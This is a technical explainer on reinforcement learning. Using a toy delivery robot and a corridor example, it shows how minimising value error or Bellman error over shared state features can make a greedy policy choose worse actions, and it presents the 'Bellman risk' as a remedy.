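# When a lower training loss gives a worse policy: Goodhart-style failures of objectives over coarse features

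## States, features, values and the losses built on them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error. It takes actions in an environment, receives numbers called *rewards*, and adjusts its behaviour to make their total as large as possible. Many agents do this indirectly, by estimating how much reward each situation leads to and then taking the action with the best estimated outcome. A designer chooses a *loss*, a number that measures how far off the estimates are, and an algorithm adjusts the estimates to reduce it.

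An agent that cannot tell certain situations apart has to give them the same estimate, and the shared estimate with the lowest loss may lead it to a worse action than one with a higher loss would. *Commit to the Bit* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2026) shows this in a corridor small enough to solve by hand. One small example is enough to introduce the terms needed to follow the argument, of which there are about a dozen.

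### A robot with three states

A *state* is a full description of the environment at one moment. Take a robot that has to deliver a parcel, in an environment with three states: the robot is at the Depot, on the Street or at the Door. It always starts at the Depot. In every state it has two actions, "go on" and "give up". Giving up ends the attempt with a reward of 0. Going on works like this:

| State | Result of "go on" | Reward |
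|---|---|---|
| Depot | The robot moves to the Street | −1 |
| Street | Half the time it reaches the Door; half the time traffic holds it on the Street | −1 |
| Door | It hands over the parcel and the attempt ends | +6 |

One attempt from start to end is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the return this way for tasks with a natural end. For tasks that never end, it shrinks later rewards by a discount factor to keep the sum finite. The parcel robot's task ends, so its return needs no discount.

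A *policy* is a rule for picking actions, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onwards. Consider the policy that always goes on. The Door has value 6. For the Street, call the unknown value $v$. Each try costs 1 and leaves the robot on the Street or at the Door with equal chance, so

$$v = -1 + \tfrac12 v + \tfrac12 \cdot 6,$$

which gives $v = 4$. The Depot is one paid step before the Street, so its value is 3. An equation like the one for the Street, which ties a state's value to the next reward and the next state's value, is a *Bellman equation*.

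Given values, the agent can choose by looking one step ahead. For each action, it adds the expected reward to the expected value of the next state, and it takes the action with the largest sum. This is the *greedy policy*. At the Depot, "go on" scores −1 + 4 = 3 and "give up" scores 0, so the robot goes on. An agent that compared only immediate rewards, −1 against 0, would give up there. The standard loop, which Bertsekas (2018) describes in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, alternates between estimating the values of the current policy and replacing that policy with the greedy policy for those values.

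The *regret* of a policy is the return lost by following it instead of the best one available. A robot that gives up at the Depot earns 0 when it could have earned 3 on average, so its regret is 3.

### Features and reactive policies

Three states fit in a table, but few interesting problems are that small. Go has about $10^{170}$ states, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2022), which is far too many to store a number for each. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, lists three things that an agent has in limited supply: data, computational resources and perceptual bandwidth. A shortage of any of them is a reason to give the agent a coarser description than the state.

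Suppose the parcel robot can sense only whether it is indoors or outdoors. It receives the label Outside at both the Street and the Door, and a different label at the Depot. Such a label is a *feature*, which the agent sees in place of the state. *State aggregation* groups states so that each belongs to exactly one feature. A function $\varphi$ maps each state $x$ to its feature $\varphi(x)$, so here $\varphi(\text{Street}) = \varphi(\text{Door}) = \text{Outside}$. Bertsekas lists "aggregation" as the optimal control term for what artificial intelligence researchers call state abstraction.

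The can-collecting robot that Sutton and Barto use as a running example chooses its actions based on a battery reading with two levels, high and low. A real battery has many charge levels within each. Whether the coarse reading comes from poor sensors or deliberate simplification, the agent must treat different situations as the same.

Neural networks group states less strictly. A network's layers turn raw input into features, and the last layer computes a value from them. Two states with identical features therefore get the same estimated value, even if their true values differ. If the features are only similar, the estimates can differ but still affect each other. Lecture notes by Kang state the general constraint that when there are far more states than adjustable weights, making the estimate for one state more accurate makes the estimates for others less accurate. Strict aggregation is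 the extreme case, and it is useful for theory because the calculations can be done exactly. A result about strict aggregation suggests what could go wrong in networks, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular network.

A *reactive policy* picks actions from the current feature alone. The robot with the indoor-outdoor sensor must therefore behave the same way on the Street as at the Door. This does no harm here, because "go on" is right in both places, but in general the best policy needs a memory of past observations, as Eberhard and colleagues point out. They also allow a reactive policy to randomise, because Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had shown that a policy with one fixed action per feature can do arbitrarily worse than a random mixture. A designer can loosen the restriction to reactive policies by putting some memory into the feature itself. In one of the mazes Eberhard and colleagues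 use, the feature is the pair of the agent's first and latest observations, and a reactive policy on such pairs does as well as any policy could.

For an agent that sees only features, "the best policy available" in the definition of regret means the best reactive policy. No training loss can make up for information the features leave out.

### Value error and Bellman error

The robot must now assign one number to Outside, although the two states with that label have true values of 4 and 6. The best number depends on how much each state counts.

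The usual weights come from the *on-policy distribution* $\mu$, the share of time steps that a policy spends in each state. A robot that always goes on spends one step at the Depot, an average of two on the Street because of the traffic, and one at the Door. So $\mu$ is ¼ for the Depot, ½ for the Street and ¼ for the Door.

The *value error* is

$$\mathrm{VE}(v) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\bigl[v(\varphi(x)) - v_\pi(x)\bigr]^2,$$

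where $v(\varphi(x))$ is the number assigned to the feature of state $x$, and $v_\pi(x)$ is the true value of $x$ under the policy $\pi$. It is the average squared gap between the assigned values and the true ones, with more weight on the states that the policy visits more. Within a feature, the number that minimises it is the weighted average of the true values. The robot is on the Street for two of every three outdoor steps, so the best number for Outside is (2·4 + 1·6)/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67. With a correct value of 3 at the Depot, a value error of 2/3 remains, and no choice of numbers gets below that as long as the two states share a label. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proposed this objective for reactive policies in 1994, so it is no straw man.

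The *Bellman error* is

$$\mathrm{BE}(v) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\bigl[v(\varphi(x)) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r' + v(\varphi(x')) \mid x\,]\bigr]^2,$$

where $r'$ is the next reward and $x'$ the next state. It is the average squared gap between an assigned value and the expected reward plus next assigned value, state by state. The true values do not appear in the formula at all; the Bellman error measures how well the estimates agree with one another and with the rewards.

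To see the difference between value error and Bellman error, suppose the robot can again tell all the states apart, so that each has its own estimate, and that its current estimates are 1 for the Depot, 2 for the Street and 6 for the Door. The estimates for the Depot and the Street are each 2 too low, so the weighted squared value error is ¼·4 + ½·4 = 3. The Bellman error is only ½. At the Depot, the reward plus the Street's estimate is −1 + 2 = 1, which matches the Depot's estimate, so the gap there is zero even though the estimate is wrong. The whole Bellman error comes from the Street, where the estimate is 2 but the look-ahead gives −1 + ½·2 + ½·6 = 3, a gap of 1 that contributes ½·1² = ½.

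When every state has its own value estimate, the distinction between the two losses matters little in the end, because both are zero at the true values and only there. If states share estimates, the losses usually can't reach zero, and different estimates may minimize each one. Both formulas also refer to the state $x$, which an agent with coarse features never observes.

### Two ways to estimate a value

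An agent rarely knows the transition probabilities, so it has to estimate values from episodes. Suppose the robot leaves the Depot, gets stuck on the Street twice, reaches the Door on its third try and delivers. The rewards are −1, −1, −1, −1 and +6, so the return from the Depot is 2.

*Monte Carlo estimation* uses whole returns. The robot records the return of 2 as one sample of the Depot's value, and the average of many samples approaches the true value of 3. The method is simple, but the robot has to wait until each episode ends, and the samples vary with the traffic.

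*Bootstrapping* means estimating a state's value from the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the robot's first step takes it from the Depot to the Street with a reward of −1, and its current estimate for the Street is 2. It can immediately move its estimate for the Depot towards −1 + 2 = 1. Temporal-difference learning works this way, using the change from one prediction to the next "as an error in the earlier" one (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015, *An Emphatic Approach to Off-policy TD Learning*). The drawback is that the target moves with the estimates. If the Street's estimate is too low, the Depot's will also be too low until the Street's improves.

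With one number per state, both methods reach the true values, given enough episodes and suitably shrinking adjustments. With the shared label, they reach different numbers even from the same experience. Monte Carlo averages for Outside tend to 14/3, the number that minimises the value error. Bootstrapped estimates tend to 4, the number that equals its own average target. Two thirds of outdoor steps start on the Street and have the target −1 + 4 = 3, and one third start at the Door and have the target 6, so the average is 4. The greedy policy goes on with either number, so the difference does not change what the robot does.

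### From the loss to the return

In an agent of this kind, the loss determines the value estimates, the estimates determine the greedy policy, and the policy determines the return. The designer wants to maximise the return, but the algorithm minimises the loss as a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for the real one because it is easier to work with.

There are decent reasons to fit value estimates first instead of optimizing the policy directly. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best reactive policy under state aggregation is NP-complete, as Eberhard and colleagues note. No known method is therefore fast on every such problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A squared error is much easier to minimize, especially when the estimate is a table of numbers. Direct optimization is still possible, however. Sutton and Barto also cover policy-gradient methods, which adjust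 the policy towards a higher expected return and need not use value estimates to choose actions.

The chain holds completely when the values are exact for the best policy, because the greedy policy is then optimal. Approximate values can be wrong without changing the policy. At the Depot, "go on" beats "give up" for any estimate of the next situation above 1, so the robot can be badly wrong about the Street and still set off. Three sets of estimates have appeared so far: the true values, with a value error of 0; the averaged ones, with 2/3; and the poor guesses of 1, 2 and 6, with 3. All three produce the same greedy policy and the same return, with zero regret. A greedy agent uses only the ranking of its actions, so better estimates that leave the ranking unchanged don't increase its return.

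That slack is harmless in the robot's case, but it points to a gap between what the losses measure and what the agent needs. Both formulas sum squared errors over states, with no term for the agent's later comparisons between actions, so an error counts the same whether or not it changes the agent's choice. The weights $\mu$ also come from the policy the agent has been following, and the greedy policy may visit other states.

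The theoretical guarantees are stronger when the estimates are close to the truth everywhere. Bertsekas cites a result that, in discounted problems where every estimate is within a fixed distance of the true value, the loop of evaluation and improvement remains stable, though it may never settle on a single policy. A small average squared error is a weaker guarantee because the error in some rarely visited state can still be large. Under aggregation, the average squared error may also have a minimum well above zero, as it did for Outside.

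Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once it is optimised in place of that goal. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores may raise scores without educating pupils better. For a value-based agent, the loss is the measure and the return is the goal.

Most discussions of the law in reinforcement learning put the faulty measure in the reward. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. That program maximises its return, but the designer specified the wrong return. The failures in the corridor and related examples arise after the reward has been specified. From here on, this report assumes that the reward is correct unless noted otherwise. A higher return is then exactly what the designer wants, and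 any harm comes from the loss, the features or the way the agent turns its estimates into actions.

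## How averaging a corridor's values leads to the wrong choice

The parcel robot's shared estimate for Outside was wrong both on the Street and at the Door, but this did no harm because going on was the right action in both places. In the corridor that Eberhard and colleagues built, the same kind of estimate keeps the agent from choosing its best action. The corridor is deterministic and hardly more complicated than the robot's environment.

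### The corridor

The agent starts in state 0 and can move left or right. State 0 has an exit on its left and a corridor of $k$ states, numbered 1 to $k$, on its right, with another exit at the far end. The agent gets a reward of $-1$ for each corridor state it enters and a reward of $k$ when it leaves on the right. Either exit ends the episode.

| State | What the agent sees | Reward on entering | Value if the agent always goes right |
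|---|---|---|---|
| Left exit | Episode over | −1 in the original, +1 here | none |
| 0 | Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to $k$ | Corridor | −1 | $x$ in state $x$ |
| Right exit | Episode over | $+k$ | none |

All the corridor states share one feature, so the agent knows that it is in the corridor but not how far along.

The values in the last column are for an agent that always goes right. It loses 1 on entering each of the $k$ corridor states and then gains $k$ at the exit, so its return from the start is $-k + k = 0$. From corridor state $x$, it still has $k - x$ states to enter before the exit, so its remaining return is $k - (k - x) = x$. The values rise from 1 in the first corridor state to $k$ in the last, one step from the payout, because the penalties come before the reward.

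In the original corridor, the left exit gives a reward of −1, so going right, for a return of 0, is better. To show how averaging fails, Eberhard and colleagues raise the left reward until leaving at once is optimal. If the left reward is +1, for example, an agent that goes right still gets 0, a regret of 1 compared with going left immediately.

The design is adapted from the T-maze, a classic test of memory that Eberhard and colleagues credit to Bakker (2001). In the T-maze, the agent receives a signal at the entrance, walks down a corridor and has to act on the signal at a junction. The corridor used by Eberhard and colleagues has no junction, and the agent has nothing to remember. Once the agent is inside, going right is best in every state (in state 1, turning back for the +1 is equally good), so a reactive policy loses nothing by treating the corridor states alike. Only the decision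 at the start matters, and the agent knows exactly where it is at that point.

### The number that minimises the value error

Suppose the agent has been going right in every episode and now fits its value estimates to that experience. It needs two numbers, $v_0$ for the start and $v_c$ for the corridor. Each episode visits the start once and each corridor state once, so the on-policy distribution gives all $k+1$ states the same weight, and the value error is

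$$\mathrm{VE}(v) = \frac{1}{k+1}\Bigl[(v_0 - 0)^2 + \sum_{x=1}^{k}(v_c - x)^2\Bigr].$$

The start has its own feature, so the agent can get $v_0$ exactly right by setting it to 0. For the corridor, as for Outside, the minimiser is the weighted average of the true values, and with equal weights that is the plain average:

$$v_c = \frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{k} = \frac{k+1}{2}.$$

Now the agent looks one step ahead from the start. Left scores 1. Right scores −1 for entering the corridor plus the corridor's estimated value, which comes to

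$$-1 + \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{k-1}{2}.$$

With two corridor states, right scores ½ and the agent correctly goes left. With three, right scores 1, which ties with left. With four, it scores 1½, and from there on the greedy policy goes right. Eberhard and colleagues give the same threshold, stating that minimising the value error makes the greedy policy suboptimal when $k$ is greater than 3.

The agent still chooses correctly inside the corridor, even though all the estimation error is there. Averaged over the corridor's states, right and left have the same chance, $(k-1)/k$, of leading to another corridor state. With the remaining probability of $1/k$, right reaches the exit and its reward of $k$, while left returns to the start, which is worth 0. The score for right is therefore higher by exactly 1, whatever the value of $v_c$. The agent makes the wrong choice one step before the corridor,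 in a state whose own value is estimated perfectly.

### Five corridor states

With $k = 5$, the true values in the corridor are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each of the six states has weight 1/6. The values in the table below are calculated from the formulas above, with $v_0$ held at its correct value of 0.

| Corridor estimate $v_c$ | Value error | Score for right | Score for left | Greedy choice | Return |
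|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.17 | −1 | 1 | Left | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Left | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | Tie | 1 or 0 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 1 | Right | 0 |

For example, in the row with $v_c = 1$, the squared gaps in the corridor are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. They add up to 30, and dividing by six gives a value error of 5. The error is lowest at $v_c = 3$, where it is still 1.67 because five states with different values share one estimate.

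The greedy choice is correct only when the corridor estimate is below 2. Suppose training starts with every estimate at 0 and lowers the loss in small steps. The corridor estimate rises steadily towards 3, and the loss falls the whole way. When the estimate reaches 2, the policy switches from the right action to the wrong one, and the return drops from 1 to 0. By then the loss has fallen from 9.17 to 2.5, which is eight ninths of the possible improvement.

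Stopping training early works here only because the estimate happened to start low. If it starts at 5, training lowers it to 3, and the greedy choice is wrong throughout. An estimate of 0 is too low for every state in the corridor, including the entrance, but it gives the right action because the error happens to favour left. The loss curve looks equally good in both runs.

Repeating the standard steps of evaluation and improvement doesn't help either. If the agent evaluates the policy of always going right, it gets a corridor estimate of 3, and the greedy policy for that estimate is again to go right. The agent therefore keeps the same policy, which has a regret of 1.

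Starting from the best policy does not prevent this error. Suppose an agent goes left in all but one of every hundred episodes, and in that one walks the corridor to the end to keep its estimates up to date. Each of these visits still passes through every corridor state once, so the returns recorded there still average 3. Once the agent's estimate for the corridor passes 2, the greedy policy switches from the left exit to the corridor. More data would make the switch more certain, because the average would get closer to 3.

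### How much the agent can lose

A regret of 1 may not seem like much. To see how large it can get, replace the +1 on the left with an arbitrary reward $L$. Going right still returns 0, so left is the better choice whenever $L$ is positive. But the greedy agent compares $L$ with $(k-1)/2$, and it therefore refuses any $L$ in the range

$$0 < L < \frac{k-1}{2}.$$

The agent's regret is $L$, the reward it turned down. With five corridor states, it gives up any sure reward below 2 and gets nothing. This limit rises to 10 with 21 states and to 50 with 101 states, so no fixed bound on the regret holds for all corridors.

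The regret grows without limit because the right exit's reward, $k$, grows with the corridor's length, but the failure remains when rewards are kept between −1 and 1. Dividing every reward by $k$ makes the right exit's reward 1 and the reward for each step in the corridor $-1/k$. The agent then refuses sure rewards of up to $(k-1)/(2k)$, which is 0.4 for five states and approaches ½ as the corridor gets longer. In a long corridor, it can therefore still lose nearly half of the largest reward in the environment. If $L$ stays at 1 in the unscaled corridor, the regret is 1 for every length above 3, so lengthening the corridor further makes the estimate worse but not the policy.

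The left exit's reward $L$ doesn't appear in the value error, because the policy under evaluation always goes right and never collects it. With $k = 5$, the loss curve is therefore the same whether $L$ is −1, +1 or +10, with a minimum of 1.67 at an estimate of 3. The greedy agent goes right when $L$ is −1 or +1, which is correct for −1 but wrong for +1. When $L$ is +10 it goes left, which is correct because 10 exceeds even the inflated estimate. Someone who saw only the final loss could not tell these cases apart. The minimum loss does grow with the length of the corridor, as $k(k-1)/12$, so a large one suggests that the feature covers states with very different values, but not whether a decision depends on the difference.

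The bias can also work against the corridor. If the signs are reversed, each corridor state gives a reward of 1 on entry and the right exit gives $-k$. Going right still returns 0, but state $x$ now has value $-x$, and with five states the average is −3. At the start, the agent therefore estimates the return from going right as $1 - 3 = -2$. If the left exit gives −1, the agent takes it and gets −1 instead of 0. Averaging over the corridor makes entering look too good when the negative rewards come first and too bad when the positive rewards come first.

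### Why the average misleads at the start

At the start, the agent has to decide whether to enter the corridor. It always enters at state 1, so the quantity it needs is the value of state 1, which is 1. With that number, right scores $-1 + 1 = 0$, exactly its true return, and the comparison with $L$ comes out correctly for every $L$. The value error supplies the average over everywhere in the corridor, in which state 1 is only one of $k$ equally weighted entries. (Eberhard and colleagues build their repair on the value at the entrance.)

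The look-ahead in effect treats the step into the corridor as a jump to a random state inside it, with every state equally likely. An expected value of $(k+1)/2$ would be correct for such a jump, but the agent actually lands at the near end, $(k-1)/2$ steps short of the average position. Each of those steps lowers the return by 1, so the agent overestimates the return from going right by $(k-1)/2$, which is also the upper limit on the rewards it wrongly refuses.

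When the agent stands in state 4 of a five-state corridor, the rest of the episode is worth 4 because the agent has already incurred the penalties for four states. Those penalties rightly have no effect on the value of state 4. But when the agent uses the average of the corridor's values to decide whether to enter, all four penalties are still to come, and the average leaves most of them out.

An estimate of 3 is still good as measured by the value error. Suppose an observer stops the agent at a random moment in a five-state corridor and has to guess the rest of its return, knowing only that it is in the corridor. A guess of 3 has the smallest expected squared error, and a guess of 1 would do much worse. The agent at the start needs a different estimate because it knows that it will have only just arrived in its next state, which the feature doesn't record.

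In a summary for lay readers, Eberhard and colleagues trace the problem to dynamic programming, the family of methods that breaks a long problem into single steps. Looking one step ahead is enough only if the value of the next situation reliably summarizes everything that follows. A full state has one value however the agent reached it, but a feature that covers several states has no single value of its own, so someone has to choose one. Averaging the states' values, a natural choice, can make the values at successive steps inconsistent. For $k = 5$, the fitted estimate for the start is 0, while the best action from the start has a score of 2.

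The Bellman error penalises such inconsistency, but in this corridor its minimum is at $v_c = k$, which is even further from the entrance value than the average is.

### The 1994 proposal

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proposes the averaged value behind the value error. It presents the average as a definition and does not propose the squared loss.

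Singh and his co-authors were looking for an alternative to the methods of the time, which made an agent estimate its hidden state before choosing an action. Such estimation takes a lot of computation and usually relies on strong assumptions, for instance that the number of states is known in advance. They wanted to study agents that act directly on what they observe, and for that they had to say what the value of an observation is. Their argument is that a state's value doesn't change just because the agent can't see the state. Whenever the environment is in state $s$, the expected return from there is still $V^\pi(s)$. They therefore called the following "a suitable definition" of the value of an observation $X$ under a policy $\pi$:

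$$V^\pi(X) = \sum_s P^\pi(s \mid X)\,V^\pi(s).$$

Here $P^\pi(s \mid X)$ is the long-run probability that the hidden state is $s$ when the agent observes $X$. For the corridor feature this probability is $1/k$ for each state, and the formula gives $(k+1)/2$.

Singh and colleagues point out that the formula is a definition, not an algorithm, because the agent can't observe the states in the sum. They also find that Monte Carlo estimation reaches this value in tasks that end, but simple bootstrapping generally doesn't. They illustrate this with an example from Sutton that has six states and five observations. Two of the observations lead to the same next observation with no immediate payoff, so bootstrapping gives both the same value, even though a payoff of 2 reliably follows a step later from only one of them. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure of bootstrapping, and in their example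 it plainly is. In the corridor, however, bootstrapping does better. Its estimates settle at 1, the value at the entrance, while Monte Carlo averages lead the greedy agent to the wrong choice.

The definition is also useful for comparing whole policies. When states are hidden, there may be no policy that maximizes every observation's value at once, so a designer has to combine the values into a single score. Singh and colleagues weight each observation's value by how often the observation occurs. The sum equals the policy's average payoff per time step divided by $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, so policies with higher scores earn more on average. The averaging is harmless here because the score covers all the states in their true proportions. The look-ahead in the corridor takes one observation's value out of that sum and uses it to judge a particular way of reaching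 that observation.

The 1994 paper doesn't recommend that use or prove that a greedy one-step choice based on these values is optimal. Its conclusion warns that hidden state removes the assumption that made the usual search for better policies efficient. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan use the averaged values differently in their follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. Their agent estimates a value for each pair of observation and action from the rewards that followed whenever it took that action on that observation. It then shifts its policy slightly towards the actions with the best estimates. They prove that if any observation has an action that beats the current average, a small enough shift raises the average reward per step.

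The paper does not include the corridor example, but the calculation is short. Suppose the five-state corridor restarts after each episode, going left earns +1, and the agent nearly always goes right. When it goes right from the start state, its rewards sum to 0 by the end of the episode. On the rare occasions it goes left, it records a reward of 1, and does so sooner. Its estimate for left is therefore higher, so it shifts towards left. The corridor's value of 3 plays no part in this decision, because the agent scores going right by the rewards that actually followed, not by one reward plus an estimate of the rest.

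So the average can be a good definition of a feature's value and still be the wrong number to use in a look-ahead. The alternative has drawbacks too, because the agent must observe rewards over long stretches before it can judge an action, it can change its policy only a little at a time, and it is guaranteed only a local maximum, a policy that no small change improves.

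## Bellman error as a training target

Judging an action by the rewards that followed it takes long stretches of experience. The Bellman error needs only single steps, so an agent can use it in the middle of an episode or in a task that never ends. When each state has its own value estimate, the Bellman error is zero in every state only if the estimates equal the true values. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) restate this standard result in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*.

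A small gap even limits the regret. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, give the general form of the guarantee for tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$:

$$\text{regret of the greedy policy} \;\le\; \frac{C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{Bellman gap}.$$

The look-ahead in this gap uses the best action, and $C$ grows with the mismatch between the training states and the states that a good policy visits. If $C$ is finite, the regret goes to zero as the gap does. But when states share an estimate, the gap often can't reach zero, and the agent's behaviour then depends on which estimates minimise the gap.

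### The corridor's three terms

Take the agent that always goes right through a corridor of $k$ states, with a reward of +1 at the left exit. Eberhard and colleagues write out its Bellman error as

$$\mathrm{BE}(v) = \frac{1}{k+1}\bigl[v_0 - (-1 + v_c)\bigr]^2 + \frac{k-1}{k+1}\bigl[v_c - (-1 + v_c)\bigr]^2 + \frac{1}{k+1}\bigl[v_c - k\bigr]^2.$$

The first term is for the start state, where entering the corridor gives a reward of $-1$. The second is for the $k-1$ corridor states that lead to another corridor state. The third is for the last corridor state, where the next step gives a reward of $k$ and ends the episode.

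The true value rises by 1 with each step, but the states in the middle term share the single estimate $v_c$. It cancels, so each of these states has a gap of exactly 1 whatever $v_c$ is. Only the first and third terms, which come from the two ends of the corridor, depend on the estimates. Setting $v_c = k$ makes the third term zero, and setting $v_0 = k-1$ then makes the first term zero. The minimum is therefore $(k-1)/(k+1)$, and no other pair of estimates reaches it.

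The look-ahead from the start now gives right a value of $-1 + k = k-1$ and left a value of 1. With two corridor states the actions tie, and with three or more the greedy policy goes right, for a return of 0 instead of 1. If the left exit gives a reward of $L$, the agent wrongly goes right for every $L$ between 0 and $k-1$. This range is twice as wide as the range for the value error.

The estimate for the start is also wrong. The start has its own feature, so aggregation doesn't prevent the agent from giving it the correct value of 0, and minimizing the value error does give 0. The Bellman error is lower at $k-1$ because that value is consistent with the inflated estimate for the neighbouring state. If a designer fixed $v_0$ at 0, the first term would pull $v_c$ towards 1 and the third would pull it equally hard towards $k$, so the minimum would be at $(k+1)/2$, the same average that the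 value error gives.

Sutton and Barto have a smaller example of this side effect. Half of all episodes start in a state A1 and pass through B to a final reward of 1. The other half start in A2 and pass through C to a final reward of 0. A1 and A2 share a feature, while B and C each have their own, so the agent can identify B and C perfectly. B is therefore worth 1 and C is worth 0, while the estimate that A1 and A2 have in common is most accurate at ½. These values leave a gap of ½ at each A state and none at B or C, so the Bellman error is 1/8. The minimum Bellman error is only 1/16, but it occurs at ½ for the A states and at the wrong values for B and C, ¾ and ¼. On each path, moving the value of B or C towards ½ replaces one gap of ½ with two gaps of ¼, whose squares add up to less.

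### Identical data, different minimisers

An agent that sees only features cannot distinguish the example with A1 and A2 from an environment with a single state A that leads to B or C at random. In that second environment every state has its own estimate, so the Bellman error is zero at the true values of 1 for B and 0 for C. Two environments that produce the same observations can therefore have different estimates that minimise the Bellman error.

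Sutton and Barto develop this into an argument about *learnability*. They call a quantity learnable if an agent could determine it from its observations given infinite experience. Their main counterexample is a pair of environments that never end and offer no choice of action. States B and B′ share a feature, and state A has a different one.

| Current state | First environment | Second environment |
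|---|---|---|
| A | Goes to B, reward 0 | Goes to B or B′ with equal chance, reward 0 |
| B | Half the time stays, reward −1; half the time goes to A, reward +1 | Goes to A, reward +1 |
| B′ | Does not exist | Goes to B or B′ with equal chance, reward −1 |

In both environments, the agent observes a single A followed by a reward of 0, and then a run of apparent Bs. Each B is followed by a reward of −1, except the last, which is followed by +1. A run of $n$ Bs has probability $2^{-n}$ in both environments, so no statistical test on these observations can distinguish them.

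Let every estimate be 0. In the first environment, the expected reward from B is ½·(−1) + ½·1 = 0, so every gap is zero and so is the Bellman error. In the second, the reward from B is always +1 and the reward from B′ is always −1, so both states have a gap of size 1. The process spends a third of its time in each state, which gives a Bellman error of 2/3.

The minimisers differ too. In the first environment, estimates of 0 are best at any discount factor. In the second, the best estimates approach −½ for A and 0 for the shared feature as the discount factor approaches 1. The step from A to B or B′ carries no reward, so the estimates should be equal, but the step from B to A earns 1, so the estimate for A should be 1 lower. An estimate of −½ for A is halfway between the two. The gap at B′ stays close to 1 for any moderate estimate, like the gaps inside the corridor, and the Bellman error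 falls to about ½.

An algorithm that receives only features and rewards must treat the two environments alike, so it can't minimise the Bellman error in both. A designer with a simulator can avoid this problem by returning it to the same underlying state and drawing a second, independent next state. Sutton and Barto note that the standard algorithm for minimising the Bellman error needs such a pair of draws whenever transitions are random. Two draws from different states that share a feature are not enough. They conclude that the Bellman error is usable only with access to the underlying states, and they call the attempt to build learning algorithms on it a misstep.

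An agent can't measure the value error from data either, but it can find the estimates that minimise it. In another pair of environments from Sutton and Barto, every state has the same feature. The first environment has one state, which gives a reward of 0 or 2 at random. The second has two states, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 2, and at each step the agent stays or switches with equal probability. Both environments produce a random sequence of 0s and 2s. If only the next reward counts, the true value is 1 in the first environment, and 0 and 2 in the two states of the second. An estimate of 1 therefore has a value error of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, but it minimises the value error in both.

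This works because the agent can measure a related quantity, which Sutton and Barto call the return error: the average squared difference between its estimate and the return it goes on to observe. The return error equals the value error plus the variance of the returns around the true values. That variance doesn't depend on the estimate, so the two losses have the same minimiser. In the example, an estimate of 1 has a return error of 1 in both environments.

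### Taking the expectation given the feature

Eberhard and colleagues propose replacing the Bellman error with the *Bellman risk*,

$$\mathcal{R}_B(v) = \sum_z \mu(z)\,\bigl[v(z) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,r' + v(z') \mid z\,]\bigr]^2,$$

where $z$ is the current feature, $z'$ is the next one, and $\mu(z)$ is the share of time steps that the agent spends in $z$. The only change is in the condition. The Bellman error computes a gap for each state, squares it and then averages over the states. The Bellman risk first averages the look-ahead over all the states behind a feature, and only then computes and squares the gap.

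For the corridor, the risk is zero if each estimate equals its average look-ahead. A step from a randomly chosen corridor state leads to another corridor state with probability $(k-1)/k$ and to the exit with probability $1/k$. The equation for the shared number is therefore

$$v_c = \frac{k-1}{k}(-1 + v_c) + \frac1k\cdot k.$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives $k v_c = (k-1)v_c - (k-1) + k$, so $v_c = 1$. The start's estimate is then $-1 + 1 = 0$. Right scores 0 and left scores 1, so the greedy agent correctly goes left for a corridor of any length.

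It may seem odd that an average over the whole corridor gives the value at its near end. The equation describes a corridor without positions, in which the agent leaves with probability $1/k$ at every step. Such an agent takes $k$ steps on average to get out. It pays 1 on all but the last of them and then collects $k$, which comes to 1. The real agent also takes $k$ steps to get out if it starts from state 1, so the two totals agree. (Eberhard and colleagues prove a general version of this under a condition on how the agent enters each feature.)

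Within a feature, the average squared gap equals the square of the average gap plus the variance of the look-aheads across its states. The Bellman error includes that variance, while the Bellman risk leaves it out by averaging before squaring. In the corridor, the look-ahead is $v_c - 1$ in every state except the last, where it is $k$. Raising $v_c$ towards $k+1$ brings these two values closer together, which reduces the variance. The Bellman error can therefore fall even as the estimate moves away from the average look-ahead.

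The value error also has a variance term, but this is the variance of the true values, which doesn't depend on the estimate. Dropping this term gives what Eberhard and colleagues call the value risk. An agent can measure the value risk from data, but its minimiser is still $(k+1)/2$, so making a loss measurable is not enough to fix the decision at the start.

With five corridor states, the three losses rank the same estimates as follows.

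| Start estimate | Corridor estimate | Value error | Bellman error | Bellman risk | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3.33 | 0 | Left |
| 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.8 | Right |
| 4 | 5 | 7.67 | 0.67 | 0.53 | Right |

Each row minimises one of the losses. Going left is better, but the only row that leads to it has the highest Bellman error of the three.

Eberhard and colleagues also prove that the Bellman risk is learnable. Suppose that several environments, each running under a fixed policy, produce the same distribution of observed features and rewards, and that in each one the probability of being in a given state converges over time. Then any assignment of values to features has the same Bellman risk in all of them, and the agent can estimate that risk with running averages of what it observes. In Sutton and Barto's pair of environments, for example, value estimates of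 0 have a Bellman risk of zero in both, because the gaps at B and B′ cancel within their shared feature. A deterministic corridor that restarts after every episode doesn't meet the convergence condition, since it cycles forever, but running averages still converge there.

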